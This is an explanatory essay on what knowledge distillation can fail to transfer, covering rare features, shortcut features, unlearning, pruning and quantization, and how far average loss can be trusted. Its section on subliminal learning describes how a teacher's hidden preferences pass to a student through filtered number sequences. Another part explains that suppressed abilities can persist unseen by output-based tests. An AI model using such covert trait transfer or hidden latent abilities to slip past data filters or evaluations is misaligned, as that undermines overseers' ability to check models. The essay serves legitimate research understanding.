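Leaving out a rare feature can raise a student's average loss less than leaving out a common one, even if the rare feature has a much larger effect when it is active. For example, a feature might be active once in a million tokens and let the teacher predict the next word with near certainty. If a student without the feature gives that word a probability of 0.7%, its loss on that token is about 5 nats higher, which raises its average loss by 0.000005 nats. Another feature might be active once in a hundred tokens and adjust the probabilities only slightly, so that leaving it out adds 0.01 nats each time. This raises the average loss by 0.0001 nats, 20 times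 as much.

Ordinary experimental noise hides differences this small. When Sarkar and Deka trained their narrowest student from two random seeds, the final losses differed by about 0.003 nats. If the effects of missing features on the loss simply add up, a student would have to lack more than 600 of the one-in-a-million features to make the same difference.

The student also gets few chances to learn such features. In Sarkar and Deka's training runs, a one-in-a-million feature would turn up about 500 times, or once every 60 steps. In between, training on everything else can undo part of what the student has learned about it.

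Both p and c depend on the transfer data, which may not reflect how the model is used. For example, half of a pharmacist's questions may require a feature that web text exercises once in a million tokens.

### Improbable outputs

The loss also gives little weight to a feature that affects only very unlikely outputs, however often it is active. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 these probabilities are reversed. The teacher evidently has features that distinguish 2s that look like 3s from 2s that look like 7s. Yet a student that swapped the two probabilities would add only about 0.000007 nats to its loss. At a temperature of 20, which they used for one student, the first image's probabilities of being a 2, 3 and 7 are in the ratio 1 : 0.50 : 0.35, and the same mistake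 adds much more to the loss.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Suppose the teacher and student assign different probabilities to one word but divide the remaining probability among the other words in the same proportions.

| Teacher's probability for the word | Student's probability | Forward divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) | Reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
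| 0.1% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

In the first row, the student assigns too little probability to a word that is plausible under the teacher's distribution. As the student's probability falls towards zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, but the reverse divergence never exceeds 0.105. A student trained on the reverse divergence can therefore drop a feature that the teacher uses to suggest an occasional alternative, with little increase in its loss. In the second row, the student assigns too much probability to a word that the teacher has nearly ruled out. Here the reverse divergence is larger, so it more strongly favors keeping features that suppress implausible words.

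On-policy distillation also changes p, because the student trains on text it has written. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave the student only the first 64 tokens of a document to continue. In this setup, a feature is exercised only if the opening or the student's own continuation activates it.

Some of their experiments also kept only the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position, a common way to save storage. The student then learns nothing about how the teacher divides the remaining probability among the other tokens, so a feature that affects only that division has no effect on the loss.

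### A digit missing from the transfer data

Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a student's transfer data. On the standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, this student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes. Most of its errors came from a bias on the logit for 3 that was much too low. When they raised this bias by 3.5, the errors on threes fell from 133 to 14, an accuracy of 98.6%.

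The correction was chosen because it gave the best results on the test set, so the 98.6% figure is slightly too high. But adjusting one constant cannot teach a network what a 3 looks like. The student had already learned that from the other digits, and its error was mainly in how common it expected 3s to be.

A harsher version of the experiment left only 7s and 8s in the transfer data. The student misclassified 47.3% of the test digits. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced the error rate to 13.2%, although it was trained on no examples of the other eight digits.

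The transfer data contained no 3s, but it probably still exercised the features of a 3, because the curves that make up a 3 also occur in 2s, 5s and 8s. The teacher's softened outputs also showed how much each of those digits resembled a 3. The result therefore gives some reason to expect that a student can handle new combinations of familiar features, but much less reason to expect it to learn a feature that nothing in the transfer data activates. For example, a student trained on transfer data without any computer code may learn about brackets and lists, but is unlikely to learn the name of a particular function.

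### Easier features that give the same outputs

A student can also match its teacher while using a different mechanism. For *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024), Wu, Lubana and colleagues made images with up to three clues to the correct class: a photograph of an object, a picture of a piece of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the class. They trained teachers and students on every combination of the clues, which gave 49 teacher-student pairings. They then randomised or removed clues to find out which ones a network relied on.

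When the box was informative in both the teacher's data and the student's, the student learned to use the box and ignored the photograph and the clothing, as its teacher had. But a student could also learn a clue that its teacher did not use. If the clothing correlated with the position of the box in the transfer data, the student could learn to recognise the clothing from a teacher that used only the box, because the clothing also predicted the teacher's outputs.

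The students had the same architecture as their teachers, so limited capacity cannot explain any of this. The penalty c for missing a feature depends on what else the student can use. If every article on a rare disease in the transfer data also contains one telltale word, a student that learns the word incurs no penalty for not learning the disease until it processes an article without the word.

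Wu and colleagues tried two other losses. One also matches how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, and the other aligns the two networks' hidden representations. Both often brought the student closer to its teacher, but neither transferred every clue.

### Abilities that the teacher has stopped showing

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) test the case in which a feature is available in the teacher but has almost no effect on its outputs. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard unlearning, a short round of training meant to remove an ability. One such method, which pushes the model's predictions on Korean text towards uniform guessing, raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 nats and left the loss on English almost unchanged.

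The model still had a hidden ability in Korean, which it recovered quickly after a little further training on the language. Lee and colleagues therefore distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized model with the same architecture, then trained the new model on Korean. The new model relearned Korean far more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. The results were similar for a larger model that had unlearned multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, though one of the three unlearning methods worked less well in that case.

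Korean made up half of the transfer data, but the teacher's predictions on it were nearly uniform, so the student could match them without learning any Korean. Here p is large and c is close to zero. The student was as large as its teacher and had room for Korean, but learning it would have barely reduced the loss.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much depends on the starting weights. They used a model trained only on English as the teacher for two students. One student started from random weights, and the other was the model that already knew Korean. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on English and Korean text. With further training on Korean, however, the student that had once known the language recovered it rapidly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The two students therefore differed internally, even though their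 outputs and loss were practically the same.

In between these extremes, they damaged the suppressed model's weights before distilling it into itself:

θ = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights left). The distilled model recovered the suppressed ability more slowly as α increased. This relationship was roughly linear for Korean, but for arithmetic the effect became substantial only once α reached about 0.55.

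Lee and colleagues did not look for Korean features inside any of the networks, and how fast a model relearns something is only indirect evidence about its features. Still, the contrast with the missing 3s makes sense, because a student with fresh weights can learn only from its teacher's outputs. The digit teacher's outputs on 2s and 8s contained information about 3s, whereas the suppressed teacher's outputs contained almost none about Korean.

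### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits even from unrelated outputs. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed the same method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher instructed to love cats writes sequences of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard anything that is not a number or a separator. A student trained on the remaining sequences then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

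Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to see in a simplified form. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting network into the teacher. A student with the same starting weights differs from the teacher's outputs on the transfer data by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

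η JᵀJ Δ

The dot product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the transfer data are about. If Δ was a gradient step that gave the teacher some trait, the student's step strengthens that trait in the student too. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because Δ then no longer leads from the student to the teacher.

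The argument covers only the first training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether it holds for a whole training run. The teacher learned to classify digits with ten of its outputs, and had three extra outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, against 10% for guessing, although individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

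At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would improve the student's match to the teacher on noise with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed this overlap from every step where it was positive, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%. The distillation loss followed practically the same curve as before, so it didn't indicate whether the student could recognize digits.

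Studies disagree on how closely related the networks must be. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect mainly by a single direction, aligned with the teacher's, that the student learns to add to its activations, and it treats having the same model as teacher and student as a requirement. Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between different models, though it was usually weak. They gave versions of Pythia-160M a preference for some animal and trained other versions on the number sequences these generated. The table gives the share of runs in which the student's probability for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in those runs alone.

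| What teacher and student have in common | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |

Shared starting weights are thus not strictly necessary, but without them little gets through.

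When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher's probabilities for "bear" and similar words were part of the loss, so this result does not show that hidden features pass freely between unrelated networks. Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss in an experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not stop, and almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter model.

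The effect also depends on details of training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. For one model, the chance of naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training data, but only to 12.9% without them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a smaller model and with a different optimiser. Things other than preferences can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students partly acquired an arbitrary numerical function that their teacher had learned, and how much they acquired varied with the function.

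This route probably transfers little from a large teacher to a small student. Networks of different widths cannot have the same starting weights, and Tang and colleagues found that Pythia-160M acquired little of the bear preference from any larger Pythia model, although models of up to 2.8 billion parameters acquired it from Pythia-160M. But students that begin as copies of some of the teacher's layers may keep features that the transfer data never exercise, because nothing in training removes them.

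### Rare features in pruned networks

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones, which appears to be the opposite of what toy models predict. The researchers pruned three language models with one to two billion parameters and trained sparse autoencoders on the original and pruned versions. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model's autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. One pruning method removed the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, also factored in how strongly each weight's input was active.

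| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth of features surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% of weights | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, smallest weights, 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, smallest weights, 50% | 64 → over 1 million | 22.5% | 0.1% |

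In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, while rare ones use more specific weights that pruning is less likely to remove together.

The pruned model in the last row of the table had a perplexity above a million, which made it useless as a language model, yet more than a fifth of its rare features counted as survivors. A direction can therefore survive in a dictionary without being a working feature.

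The autoencoders may also have produced part of the pattern. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds shared less than 4% of their entries, while those trained on the original and lightly pruned models shared 50% to 80%. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as proof that they measured real effects of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, so the autoencoders for the original and pruned models probably began with the same random dictionary. Training changes an entry only when it is active, so a rare entry might match its counterpart because neither had moved far from where it started. Repeating the comparison with different seeds, or measuring how far the matched entries had moved, would show whether this happened.

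The study also tested whether surviving features mattered more to the model's predictions, by deleting features one at a time. Deleting a survivor changed the predictions about as much as deleting any other feature. In the original Gemma 3, for example, the change was 0.695 nats for survivors and 0.696 for the rest. Both figures are very large for a single feature, probably because the procedure also replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which missed 37% of their variance. If that error caused most of the change, the test was too insensitive to detect differences between features.

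### Rare features after quantization

Quantization stores the same weights with fewer bits. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used one fixed autoencoder for each model to avoid having to match dictionaries. Duan ran both the original and the quantized model on the same text and counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two had a correlation above 0.9. With 6-bit weights, 62% of features survived in Pythia-70M and 51% in Gemma-2-2B.

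Frequent features were again more vulnerable, so the pruning result is less likely to come from the autoencoders alone. But a feature's strongest activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma, 5% of features in the bottom quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the top quarter. Rounding the weights adds noise, and a strong signal stands out against noise whether or not it is frequent. Once Duan allowed for activation strength, rarer features were no more fragile than others and, if anything, survived better. Pruning to a similar perplexity damaged largely the same features as rounding did.

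The study excluded every feature active on fewer than one in a thousand tokens, so its "rare" features are only moderately rare. A feature active on one in a million tokens is a thousand times rarer than this cutoff.

Neither result contradicts the toy models, which describe what a network learns when it minimises a loss in a narrow layer. These pruned and quantized networks kept their full layer width and had no further training. They already had the weights behind each rare feature, so whether the feature survived depended on how badly pruning or quantization damaged those weights, not on how much the feature contributed to the loss. A student with random starting weights has to learn every feature itself, so a feature's contribution to the loss matters a great deal.

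Some developers prune a model first and distil afterwards, as with the Minitron student of Llama. Borobia and colleagues point out that retraining could change which features survive. Experiments by Lee and colleagues hint at how, since the more they damaged the weights with noise before distillation, the less remained of an ability that wasn't needed to reduce the loss.

### What an average score can establish

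Hinton and colleagues' student trained without 3s made 206 errors on the 10,000 test digits before they corrected its bias. Its accuracy was still 97.9%, but it got 13% of the 3s wrong and only 0.8% of the other digits. The problem was visible because 3s make up a tenth of the test. If an ability matters on one question in a thousand, losing it lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 0.4 points for a score near 80% on a 10,000-question test.

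An average can even improve while features deteriorate. In Duan's Gemma model, 7-bit weights lowered perplexity by 5.6%, yet 18.7% of the features fell below the threshold for survival. (The model's perplexity was unusually high to begin with, so this should not be taken to mean that rounding made it better in general.)

For common features, a low average loss is more informative. Divergence is never negative, so if a student's average divergence from its teacher is D, its average divergence on the tokens where some feature is active can be at most

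D / p

If D is 0.02 nats, the limit for a feature active on a tenth of tokens is 0.2 nats, which is low enough to rule out any serious failure. For a feature active once in a million tokens, the limit rises to 20,000 nats, which is too high to rule out even a severe failure.

Adding more test data of the same kind is an inefficient remedy, because a random text must be about 3 million tokens long to have a 95% chance of containing a one-in-a-million feature. It is far more efficient to pick out passages where the feature is active in the teacher and compare the two models' predictions there. This test would detect a student that has lost the feature or replaced it with an easier one, provided some of the passages lack the clues that usually accompany the feature. It would not detect an ability that the student has kept but does not show. In the experiments with Korean, such an ability appeared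 only after further training.
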